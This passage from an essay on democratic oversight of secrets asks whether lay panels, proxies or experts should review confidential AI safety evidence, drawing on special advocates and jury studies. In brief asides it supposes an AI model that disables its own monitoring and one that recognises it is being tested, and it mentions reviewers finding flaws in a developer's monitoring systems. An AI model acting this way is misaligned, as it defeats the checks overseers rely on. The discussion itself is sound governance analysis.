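Guerrero draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to explain why the consent of 300 people should count as everyone's. If a randomly chosen member comes to accept a secret programme after hearing the evidence, this is some reason to think that similar people would have accepted it too, even though the member does not take instructions from voters. A panel's verdict would thus indicate what the public would think if it could know the facts.

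But if consent without the facts is empty, the panel's study of the file does not change that for everyone outside the panel. The panel can show that people would probably have agreed, but not that they did agree. Dahl's idea of delegation offers a better defence. The public can understand how the panel was formed, what it may see and when it must report without knowing the secrets. It can knowingly hand over the decision on those terms, as long as it can tell whether the panel and the officials are keeping to them.

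Requiring security clearances also makes it harder to infer the public's views from the panel's. Guerrero would consider excluding people with certain criminal convictions, and asks whether the secrecy rules would need to differ much from those that bind members of Congress. Members of Congress, however, see secrets because of their office and do not need a clearance. If security officials could reject citizens after the draw, for example because of debts or relatives abroad, the panel would no longer be a random sample, and the officials would be helping to choose the people who oversee them.

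### The premises of the direct argument

Put together, the case for direct access has the following steps:

1. People who bear a serious risk that others impose on them are entitled to a say in whether to accept it.
2. A say without the relevant facts is empty.
3. Some of the relevant facts cannot safely be made public.
4. Lay members can understand those facts well enough to judge them (comprehension).
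5. They will keep the facts secret (discretion).
6. They can report to the public in a way that gives it good reason to rely on them, without disclosing the facts (accountability).
7. The people who make the decision will take account of what they conclude (influence).
8. Some lay people should therefore see the secret facts on behalf of the rest.

The principles about risk and consent are moral claims, and experiments cannot refute them. People who think only outcomes matter will reject these principles but may still favour lay access if it leads to better decisions. The claim that some facts must stay secret is partly factual, but outsiders have trouble testing it because the evidence is secret.

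Evidence could overturn the claims about comprehension, discretion, accountability and influence. The argument would be seriously weakened if lay members given time and good explanations still reached conclusions that had little to do with the evidence, or if they leaked more often than the officials who already hold the secrets. Accountability would fail if the public could not tell whether a panel had examined a file carefully or simply approved it. If decision-makers routinely ignored such panels, lay members would take on legal duties of silence without influencing decisions. A powerless panel could even do harm, since a company or agency could cite its existence as proof of public consent.

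Guerrero anticipates the objections that ordinary people may misunderstand experts, defer to them too readily, or let a few confident members dominate the discussion. He replies that elected politicians may have no technical training either, and that organisers can structure discussions to make it harder for a few people to dominate. In some cases, he suggests, members might even hold a binding vote without discussing the matter first. He does not mind some deference where experts agree, and he sees a benefit in making experts explain themselves to people outside their field. These replies are reasonable, but they mostly show that a body chosen by lottery need not do worse than an elected legislature. For an AI developer's safety evidence, the more obvious comparison is with a trained evaluator.

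### Access by proxy

The proxy view requires less of lay people, who do not have to understand raw technical records or keep them secret, because somebody else reads them. Dahl's account of delegation fits this view well, since the lay members would decide the terms on which an expert acts for them.

In practice, the members would study the public material and write down what they want to know. They would appoint a cleared adviser to read the secret file and report back in terms its owner could accept. The members would ask further questions and then reach their own conclusion. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to seven questions. Under the proxy view, a lay panel would write those questions.

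The British special advocate is the most developed example of a proxy working under strict secrecy. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights found that Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist whom Britain wanted to deport as a security threat, had no effective way to challenge a decision based on secret evidence. Parliament then created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear such evidence without the person concerned present. A security-cleared barrister, the special advocate, represents that person's interests in the closed hearings. Parliament later extended the system to other proceedings, including civil claims against the government in 2013.

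The special advocate can talk freely to the person and their ordinary lawyers until the government hands over the closed material. After that, the advocate may not communicate with them about the case unless the tribunal permits it, and the government can object to the request. The person may still write to the advocate through a lawyer, but without permission the advocate can only acknowledge the letter. In the closed hearing, the advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses, challenges the secret evidence and argues that the government should disclose more of it.

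The rule exists because an innocent question can reveal a secret. If an advocate asked a man where he had been on a particular evening, the man would learn that somebody had been watching him then. Similarly, if a cleared adviser asked members of a lay panel how they would feel about an AI model that could disable its own monitoring, they might guess that the developer had one.

Critics object that the advocate cannot ask the person about the secret evidence, even though only the person may be able to explain it. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that an advocate could not usefully represent a detainee who knew too little about the allegations to give effective instructions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the ruling that year to control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. Many special advocates agree with the critics. When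 the government consulted on extending the system in 2011, they told it that closed procedures were inherently unfair and that they had no practical way to call their own evidence.

Defenders argue that the system is better than its probable replacement, in which a judge or official would read the secret evidence with nobody there to argue against it. They can also point to cases that special advocates have helped to win. In 2004 the Court of Appeal left standing the tribunal's decision in favour of M, a Libyan whom the government had detained without trial as a suspected terrorist. Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, said the procedure was not ideal but the case showed that special advocates could secure justice for detainees.

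A lay panel would lose less than a detainee from a ban on contact with whoever has read the secret file. A detainee knows things about his own life that his advocate needs, while randomly chosen citizens rarely know anything about a developer's records. They contribute questions and a judgment about acceptable risk, much of which they can settle before their adviser reads the file. Panels with practical experience would lose more. At Oak Ridge, for instance, a former test site worker could say how people there wore their radiation badges, and a contractor reading the exposure records alone could not have asked him.

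A larger weakness is that people who have not seen a file often do not know what to ask about it. The adviser will notice things the panel did not ask about and must decide whether to mention them. If the panel depends entirely on that decision, the adviser becomes a small guardian in Dahl's sense. The panel could reduce the problem by choosing the adviser itself, keeping the power to dismiss them, and asking them to say publicly whether the owner of the secret had refused any request. Special advocates cannot give that much control to the people whose interests they represent, because by law they are not responsible to them.

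### Proposals for lay bodies over AI

Guerrero's complaint applies even more strongly to AI companies. Voters who don't know about a secret policy can at least vote against the government that made it, but most people who bear the risks of a frontier model have no vote in the company that built it. Several writers have proposed that randomly selected citizens help govern AI, but their proposals don't specify whether those citizens would see confidential material.

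Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, outlined the most concrete proposal, the People's AI Constitution Council, in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* in June 2026. A constitution here is a document that sets out the values and instructions a developer trains its model to follow, such as the one Anthropic has written for Claude. The council would have 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI labs, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Developers could sell a model to the federal government only if they had trained it on one of the three.

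This would give the council real influence because federal contracts are valuable, although a company could forgo them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would assess how models trained under each constitution perform and warn about new risks, but it would have no say in the choice. Frazier does not say whether council members could see the center's full results, or anything else that developers do not publish. His design is close to the proxy view, with federal testers as the cleared advisers, except that he does not have the council appoint them or set their questions. He also wants experts from government and industry to compile the training materials, so the companies affected by the council's choice would help compile them.

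Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, propose a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. The global assembly would agree on limits for AI and draft a universal bill of rights to guide its development, and the local ones would work out policies for their own jurisdictions. The United Nations would commission the process, and former members of citizens' assemblies would help to run it. A worldwide body fits the principle that those who bear a risk should have a say, because a model can put people at risk outside the country where its developer is based.

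Landemore and colleagues wrote partly in response to a congressional hearing where the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested that scientists should get early access to new AI systems to test them. They objected that neither Marcus nor Sam Altman, who also testified, had mentioned the public. But they did not ask for the public to get early access too, and they did not discuss confidential material. They argued for random selection because it brings in a range of experience, and cited evidence that the resulting recommendations match public preferences better and win more acceptance.

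In July 2026 DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, published *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which considers how assemblies on any subject should use AI tools. The paper does not propose a lay body to oversee AI developers, and its recommendations to organisers, governments and technologists include no request for confidential access. One of its warnings would still matter to a panel that had such access. Chwalisz and colleagues think that AI weakens people's reasoning when it gives them ready-made conclusions or weighs competing views for them, but can help when it makes dense material more accessible or sorts the questions that members want to put to experts. The Hugging Face reviewers relied on AI agents to analyse transcripts that were too long to read. Lay members given the same transcripts would need that help even more,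 and would find the AI's mistakes harder to spot.

Frazier's council and Landemore's assemblies would mostly decide what AI systems should value and which limits they should respect. Dahl's minipopulus worked from public information on such questions, and citizens can probably answer them without secret files. The case for access is stronger when a panel has to judge whether a particular company has met its commitments. Frazier's council could choose a constitution after reading a few public documents, but its members could not tell whether a lab's unreleased model followed it unless they, or someone they trusted, had seen the lab's internal test results.

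## The case for publishing instead, or leaving secrets to experts

Some critics of secrecy would say that a lab should publish the test results that Frazier's council could not see, so that nobody has to trust a panel or its adviser about what they showed. They worry that the public would learn too little from a panel sworn to silence. Other critics would leave the results with specialists and ask citizens only which values and risks they accept, because they worry that too many people would otherwise learn the secret.

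### Publishing instead

In 2006 the American attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that warrantless surveillance had been extremely helpful against terrorism, but that he could not give examples because the programme was highly classified. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* treats his remark as an argument from "suppressed evidence". People who cannot see such evidence can doubt it only on other grounds, such as the government's past bad faith.

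Suppose a hundred randomly chosen citizens had read the examples and agreed with Gonzales. Nobody else would know more about the surveillance, but sceptics would have to doubt those citizens as well as the attorney general, which most people would probably find harder. If officials had picked the examples to favour their case, the panel would have made a weak case look strong.

Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, similarly worries that people will assume the targets of American intelligence surveillance have received due process because a court approves it. The court sits in secret and sees evidence from only one side. By 2002 it had apparently refused only one of more than 10,000 applications. The judges may have approved applications automatically, or government lawyers may have brought only strong ones, but the public cannot tell which explanation is right.

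Sagar argues that the problem arises because members of a secret committee cannot expose wrongdoing on their own. Alexander Hamilton, defending the US Constitution in *The Federalist*, assumed that at least one legislator would be perceptive enough to detect a conspiracy and honest enough to tell the voters. But there is little point in entrusting a secret to a committee if any one member may reveal it, so the committee has to decide together, presumably by majority vote. A majority from the governing party may hide abuses, and a majority from a rival party may disclose secrets to embarrass the government.

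Sagar developed the argument in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He considers letting a small core group in Congress see everything the executive branch does. According to the Claremont Review of Books, he rejects this proposal because the group's conduct would be hidden, so the public would have reason to suspect its members too.

A panel chosen by lottery would have no party leaders to please and no election to win, so it would probably avoid much of this partisanship. But Sagar's more basic objection would still apply. Overseers who work in secret may do their job well, but outsiders cannot know when they do, and so lack a good reason to trust them.

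### How access can quiet critics

Advocates of publication also fear that companies and agencies could use access to silence their critics. A developer might, for example, invite a persistent critic to read an internal risk report on condition that she signs a confidentiality agreement. She would then have to consider whether each new remark about the company draws on something she read, and the company's lawyers might claim that it does. If she said less, the public could not tell whether the report had reassured her or the agreement was keeping her quiet, and the company could still truthfully say that it had shown its critics the evidence.

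This can happen even when the company acts in good faith. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to stay on good terms with the people they review, as the Hugging Face reviewers admitted they had partly done. Sagar notes the same pressure on congressional investigators, who must keep working with the officials they investigate.

A critic who accepts these terms may still learn little. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee, for example, found out about the warrantless surveillance programme from the news. Sagar expects officials to share the least with committees that contain many potential critics.

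A confidentiality undertaking endangers public debate most when the owner of the secret chooses which critics to invite. Members chosen by lottery have usually not campaigned on the subject, so binding them to secrecy takes less away from the debate. A company could still tell campaigners outside the panel that ordinary citizens had looked at the evidence and were satisfied. An undertaking could do less harm to the critics it binds if it stated that they may repeat anything they can support from public sources.

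### Thompson on justified secrets

Advocates of publication can accept that some secrets are legitimate. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a principle for deciding which ones. He starts from a conflict within democracy. Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies that they might well approve of would fail if officials disclosed them. For these policies, he writes, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy".

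Thompson argues that a government may keep a secret only if it has justified doing so in a process that is not secret. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), he and Amy Gutmann turned this idea into a more detailed test. Officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and they must not hide that they are doing so. Citizens should be able to decide beforehand whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. An AI developer that met this test could withhold the exact steps by which a model helped a tester plan a biological attack, but it would have to publish that it tests for this ability, what result would stop a release, and that it is withholding some results.

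*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) supports Thompson's view that some of the best reasons for secrecy are also reasons for openness. A general right to information does not specify which documents people may see, so legislators have to define it, usually in a freedom of information law, and in doing so they also decide what the public may not see. In 2013, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's right to information held by Serbia's intelligence agency. The court relied on the fact that Serbia's information commissioner had already ordered the agency to release it.

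This defence of secrecy applies less well to AI companies. Legislators protect trade secrets, but in most places elected officials have not decided whether a company may treat evidence about dangers to the public as a trade secret.

Sagar doubts that Thompson and Gutmann's test would restrain officials much, because giving reasons for a secret can reveal part of it. American agencies long refused even to publish the total intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had risen or fallen, and that the debate would soon reach the details of the agency's work. The officials the test is meant to restrain would also decide when an explanation was too risky to give. They might offer only vague reasons, such as "security", and a company could do the same.

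Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, goes further in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). Governments often argue that secrecy overrides the public's right to hold them to account once a threat is serious enough. Mokrosinska replies that officials can lower this threshold each time they meet an unforeseen threat, until the right means very little. The British government used a power meant for exceptional cases to veto the release of Cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq. The information commissioner observed that requests for Cabinet minutes seemed always to count as exceptional.

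Mokrosinska concludes that necessity cannot give a government the authority to keep secrets in breach of its normal principles. At most, people may later find, all things considered, that they do not regret what it did. Her argument would also apply to secrets approved by a lay panel, because the panel could not supply authority that the government lacks.

### Leaving the secrets to experts

The opposing case does not have to be hostile to lay people. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, gives a clear statement of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Xiyue, who posts under that name alone, is drawn to citizens' assemblies, partly after attending a school that made decisions by Quaker consensus. The essay divides the work that an assembly might do on AI into four tasks:

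- **Stating values.** An assembly decides what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept in return. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this and gives the French Citizens' Convention for Climate as an example. Its members turned a target for cutting emissions into policy proposals while debating who should bear the burden.
- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it is usually urgent and needs expertise that assemblies rarely have. Showing an assembly the necessary information could also create information hazards.
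- **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials act, but within limits that an assembly has helped to set beforehand.
- **Reviewing legitimacy.** Afterwards, an assembly judges whether the institutions involved acted as they should have.

American courts have used similar reasoning about expertise for decades. Since 1974 federal judges have had the power to decide for themselves whether an agency properly classified a requested document, but they have rarely overruled the agency. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court said the CIA's director deserved great deference because he, unlike judges, must be familiar with "the whole picture". Lay members without that picture could likewise miss what a harmless-looking fact reveals when they decide what to ask for or what to say in public.

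If judges defer to experts about what is dangerous to disclose, experts can keep almost anything secret by saying that outsiders would not understand the danger. In a case from 1980, the activist Morton Halperin sought the names and fees of private lawyers the CIA had hired. The agency replied that a trained analyst could work out the size and nature of a covert operation from a large legal bill. The court accepted this, saying it lacked the expertise to do otherwise. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books thought the agency's argument implausible.

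Advocates of expert control have a stronger argument when they say that each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With ten people, the chance is about 1%, and adding twenty equally careful lay members would raise it to about 3%. With a thousand employees, the chance is about 63%, and adding the same twenty would raise it by less than one percentage point.

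The leak rate here is invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact figure. Adding readers matters most for secrets that very few people hold. Sagar gives an extreme example, the operation that smuggled American diplomats out of Iran after the 1979 embassy seizure. He rejects sharp limits on the president's power to withhold information from Congress because lives sometimes depend on complete secrecy.

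Speed is a strong argument for relying on experts in the first hours of an incident. A company that has to stop its agents attacking another firm cannot wait for organisers to recruit an assembly by post. But parts of the diagnosis can take weeks or months, and an existing panel could follow them, so the case for excluding lay members from that slower work has to rest on expertise and the risk of leaks.

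### How much could a developer publish?

If developers could safely publish everything that matters, nobody would need a confidential panel. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) suggests a way to examine whether they could. Mark Chinen, a law professor, studied the claim that governments must protect their intelligence sources and methods. He found that the need for secrecy is weaker if people already know about a method in general terms, or if an opponent could do little with the details. Protecting a method also matters only as much as the information it produces. He accepts that some secrets are vital, like the American ability to read Japanese diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but thinks people should heavily discount a claim of secrecy when its defenders cannot answer hard questions about it.

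Much undisclosed information about models would do poorly on these tests. A developer could publish the results that would make it delay a release, the date it discovered an incident, and whether it ran the evaluations it had promised. None of this would help anybody build a weapon. Some of it might help a competitor, but that is a commercial cost, not an information hazard. OpenAI's redaction of data figures from METR's Hugging Face report is an example.

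Other information would be dangerous to publish. A company could say how many vulnerabilities METR's reviewers had found in its monitoring systems and how many it had fixed, but it could not safely describe them in full until it had fixed them all. A company could also publish its conclusion about whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but the transcripts behind that conclusion might help them do it. On some of the most serious risks, readers would then have the company's conclusion without the evidence.

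Publication therefore cannot cover everything that matters, and its advocates also need somebody to decide what can be published. Whoever decides must see all the material, and outsiders cannot fully check their choices. Sagar calls this the gatekeeper problem and finds no way to eliminate it, even by giving the job to a legislator or a newspaper editor. The best case for publication is that developers should publish whatever they safely can before they show anything to a panel. The panel would then review only the remainder and judge whether the developer had withheld too much.

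### Judging an institution without its evidence

Xiyue keeps technical diagnosis away from assemblies but lets them judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. These tasks are hard to separate, because whether a decision was legitimate often depends on what the people who made it knew.

The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with classified information that it said showed Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to terrorists. Chinen notes that neither claim was true. Anyone can now see that the government was wrong, but a reviewer has to know what was in its intelligence reports to decide whether officials lied, were careless or made a reasonable mistake. Similarly, if a released AI model helped a criminal, the developer would look much worse if its own staff had warned of the danger than if its tests had found nothing.

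An assembly could judge some matters from public documents, such as whether a company published a report it had promised. But checking even a simple deadline can require internal records. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and without a company's logs, the assembly would have to accept the company's date of discovery.

By the time of a later review, the company may have fixed the vulnerabilities and be able to safely publish evidence that would have been dangerous during the incident. The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham defended later public review because the harm from disclosure eventually passes, but he admitted that for defence and foreign relations the harm might have no foreseeable end. Evidence can also disappear before anyone reviews it, as when officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, a 1980s scandal over secret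 arms sales.

Specialists could give an assembly their diagnosis as evidence, with the dangerous details removed. This would preserve most of Xiyue's division of labour, provided the specialists could also report what the institution knew and when. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was too narrow for this. To judge reliably, the assembly would need either a broader report from specialists the company did not control or a representative to read the company's records.

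Limits set in advance may also fail in an emergency nobody foresaw. Mokrosinska cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who asks readers to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law and then to imagine one not on the list. Officials facing that emergency could claim that it justified setting the list aside. Officials could make the same claim about an assembly's limits on emergency action at an AI company. A later review could discourage them from making it too readily, but only if reviewers could find out how serious the emergency had been.

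The table shows what each view assumes about comprehension, discretion, accountability and influence, the four disputed premises in the argument for direct access.

| View | Comprehension | Discretion | Accountability | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Lay members can understand the evidence, given time and good explanations | They will keep it secret | The public can have good reason to rely on a panel without seeing the evidence | Decision-makers will take account of the panel's conclusions |
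| Access by proxy | Lay members can ask good questions and judge a cleared adviser's answers | Only the adviser has to keep the secret | The public can rely on the panel if the panel can control its adviser | Decision-makers will listen to a panel that has not read the file |
| Publish instead | The public and outside experts can judge published evidence | Few secrets are worth keeping | The public has no good reason to rely on a body sworn to silence | A secret panel mostly lends credibility to decisions, while public evidence creates real pressure |
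| Leave secrets to experts | Lay people can judge values and legitimacy but cannot diagnose technical failures | Every additional reader adds risk | Later review can hold experts and officials to account | Assemblies can shape decisions by setting limits beforehand and reviewing conduct afterwards |

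## Whether lay people can understand secret technical evidence

Trial juries are the best available test of whether lay people can understand secret technical evidence, because American courts regularly show them such evidence and ask them to decide what it proves. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco had to decide whether Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, had stolen secrets about the chips and data centres that Google uses to train its AI models.

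### How a trade secret reaches a jury

A party claiming a trade secret must first identify it, which also limits how much the jurors have to learn. In Waymo v. Uber, a civil suit over self-driving cars, Waymo began with more than 100 claimed secrets, and Judge William Alsup told it to choose fewer than ten for trial. In a criminal case, prosecutors describe the secrets in the indictment. The indictment of Ding, a former Google AI engineer, grouped them into seven categories. After his trial, his lawyers argued that prosecutors should have identified "particular portions" of each document as the secret. The Justice Department replied that the lawyers misunderstood the law, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026).

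A protective order then controls who may read the material while the lawyers prepare. The lawyers often also ask the judge to seal the documents they file, which keeps those documents out of the public record. In the *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), from a copyright suit against the AI company, the court cited a strong presumption of public access and said that citing a protective order was not enough to justify sealing. It complained that "an epidemic of oversealing" had affected both sides early in the case.

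Documents jurors see are even harder to seal. In a 2025 order in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC*, the judge said that any disputed document admitted as evidence would not warrant sealing. The owner of a secret therefore risks disclosing it by going to trial. Some owners probably settle or rely on less sensitive documents instead, so jurors may rarely see the secrets that companies value most.

Judges can still hide a document from the gallery while the jurors look at it. Waymo asked Alsup to close the courtroom, and a coalition of media organisations objected. He refused in January 2018 and instead ordered screens with three levels of visibility, so that witnesses and jurors could read some documents that the press and public could not, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *Judge Refuses to Close Courtroom During Trade Secret Trial* (2018). The jurors saw the same evidence as they would have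 in a closed courtroom.

Each side then calls experts, and the judge decides what they may talk about. Before Ding's trial, Judge Vince Chhabria limited the testimony of James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer. Pooley could describe good ways to protect trade secrets and the compromises that companies make, but not Google's own practices, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025). Such limits protect jurors from testimony that goes beyond an expert's competence, but they also mean that jurors hear only some of the available evidence and usually don't know what the judge left out.

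At the end of a trial, the judge tells the jurors what the law requires the prosecution or the plaintiff to prove. The jurors then answer questions based on those instructions on a verdict form. On many criminal forms, they mark only whether the defendant is guilty of each charge. Ding's jurors also had to mark which documents they believed were trade secrets that he had stolen.

### What Ding's jurors had to decide

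Prosecutors said that Ding copied text from internal Google documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial focused on 105 of them, which the prosecutors had picked, so much of the sorting that a lay reader would find hardest was already done.

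The documents covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processing units, the more common type of AI chip. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Ding faced seven charges of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. A document legally counted as a trade secret only if it was secret, was reasonably protected and had value because it was secret. For the theft charges, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended to benefit somebody other than Google. For economic espionage, they had to prove that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

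Both sides tried to make the technology familiar to the jurors. Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich said that taking one of the documents was like taking "a single puzzle piece" and calling it valuable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She said Google had already published much of the technology in patents, and that one item marked "Confidential" was an image of a cartoon. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google took ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

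The experts disagreed about the documents' value. Eslinger (2026), in *Stolen Google AI Info Valuable To Rivals And China, Jury Told*, reported that the prosecution questioned an MIT computer science professor and a foreign policy expert. A government expert testified that the technology was extremely valuable to competitors and not public. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, said that nobody could use the documents to copy Google's data centre technology. Miller (2026), in *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*, reported that Novak thought some of the information would be valuable to competitors, but Eslinger's *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (2026) summarised the same day's defence testimony as saying that the documents had minimal value to them. Since the two legal reporters described his testimony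 so differently, the jurors may have understood it differently too.

Some of the dispute needed no engineering knowledge. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google's system of confidentiality labels made no sense. Jurors could judge from their own experience of workplaces whether Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the documents. They probably depended more on the experts to decide whether a patent had already revealed what an internal document contained, because that required comparing two technical texts.

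### The verdict and its later history

The jury convicted Ding of all fourteen charges on 29 January 2026 after about three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That is less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents, even if the jurors discussed nothing else.

They do not seem to have accepted every document, however. In a motion for a new trial, the defence said that the jurors had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The defence's total differs from the 105 documents that reporters mentioned, but if its count is roughly right, the jurors accepted about fifteen secrets, or about two per category. They may have examined the evidence closely and rejected most of it, or they may have stopped looking once they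 agreed on enough secrets to convict.

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, saying there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and the company he was forming in China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded potential jurors of Chinese descent. On 20 August he overturned all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

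The espionage charges failed because Ding finished uploading the files in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intention from the later conduct, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files again in December 2023, but Chhabria told them they had never argued to the jury that this download was itself a theft. He wrote in his ruling that the evidence only suggested that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

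In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October, Ding was appealing.

The jurors' clearest mistake was therefore about what a man intended and when, the sort of question people usually trust juries to answer. The expert testimony about China's ambitions may have made the connection to its government look stronger than it was. A lay panel that had just heard about catastrophic AI risks could similarly read too much into an ambiguous test result. The theft convictions are weaker evidence that the jurors understood the technology, because a judge overturns a verdict for lack of evidence only if no rational jury could have reached it. A verdict can survive even if some jurors misunderstood a lot.

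### Waymo v. Uber

Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, accused a former engineer, Anthony Levandowski, of taking about 14,000 files before founding a start-up that Uber bought. The trial opened on 5 February 2018 and concerned eight alleged secrets about lidar, the laser sensors that let a car detect its surroundings. The companies settled on the fifth day. Uber gave Waymo a stake of about 0.34% in itself, then worth about $245 million, and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information.

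By then the jurors had heard from Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, and had seen messages between him and Levandowski. Waymo's lawyers had also played a clip of the "greed is good" speech from the film *Wall Street*. Most of this evidence was about people, meetings and money, and the jurors had heard much less about how the sensors worked. They never had to decide whether any of the eight alleged secrets was really secret. The case shows how a court can let jurors see a confidential document in a public trial, but it provides little evidence of whether they would have understood it.

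### Do judges and juries agree?

Since nobody knows the right verdict in most real trials, researchers have often compared juries' verdicts with what judges would have decided. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges across the United States to record how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials that juries heard. The judges agreed with the juries in about 78% of cases, and when they disagreed, the juries were usually more lenient. Disagreement was no more common in cases that the judges considered hard to understand.

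Theodore Eisenberg, Valerie Hans and colleagues (2005) partly repeated this study in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, using questionnaires from more than 300 trials in four places, and found essentially the same rate of agreement. In *Trial Complexity*, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) studied 160 civil and criminal trials in 33 states and also found that judges and juries did not disagree more when a trial was more complex.

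If jurors were often lost in complicated cases, their verdicts should differ more from the judges' verdicts in those cases, and these studies found no sign of that. But agreement doesn't prove that jurors understood the evidence, because judges are lay people in most technical subjects too. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the Gatekeepers*, surveyed 400 state judges about the standards for admitting scientific evidence. Fewer than one in ten showed a clear understanding of error rates, or of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong. A judge and a jury may also agree because both found the same expert likeable. Few of the trials would have involved anything as technical as the design of a supercomputer.

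### Testing what jurors understand

Mock trials allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask participants questions with known answers. Hans, David Kaye and colleagues (2011) ran such a test in *Science in the Jury Box*, showing 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a video of a robbery trial in which experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs. Relatives on the mother's side share this type of DNA, so a match cannot identify one person. The participants then deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

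Most participants understood the main points of the evidence, but many made mistakes about what a match meant. People with more education, or more experience of science and mathematics, did better. These results are moderately encouraging for lay panels, but they also suggest that a panel chosen purely by lottery would include some members who misunderstood important evidence. An organiser who noticed this might be tempted to select for education, which would make the panel less representative, just as vetting members for clearances would.

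Jurors can have trouble noticing that a study is badly designed. Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Bull Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial in which an expert described a psychological study. In some versions the study had no control group, and in others it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or a researcher whose expectations could have influenced the participants. The mock jurors rated the evidence lower only when the control group was missing, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts.

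This weakness would matter a great deal for AI safety evidence. A developer's evaluation might show no dangerous behaviour because the model is safe, because the test was too easy, or because the model recognised that it was being tested. The reported figure could be the same in each case. Lay members who did not think to ask which explanation was true could understand the whole evaluation and still draw the wrong conclusion.

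When people cannot follow an argument, they may judge the person making it instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed mock jurors a case about whether chemical exposure had caused an illness. Impressive credentials made the expert more persuasive when his testimony was complicated, but made little difference when it was simpler. AI developers employ many of the most distinguished researchers in the field, so a panel that heard only complicated explanations from them would tend to be too trusting.

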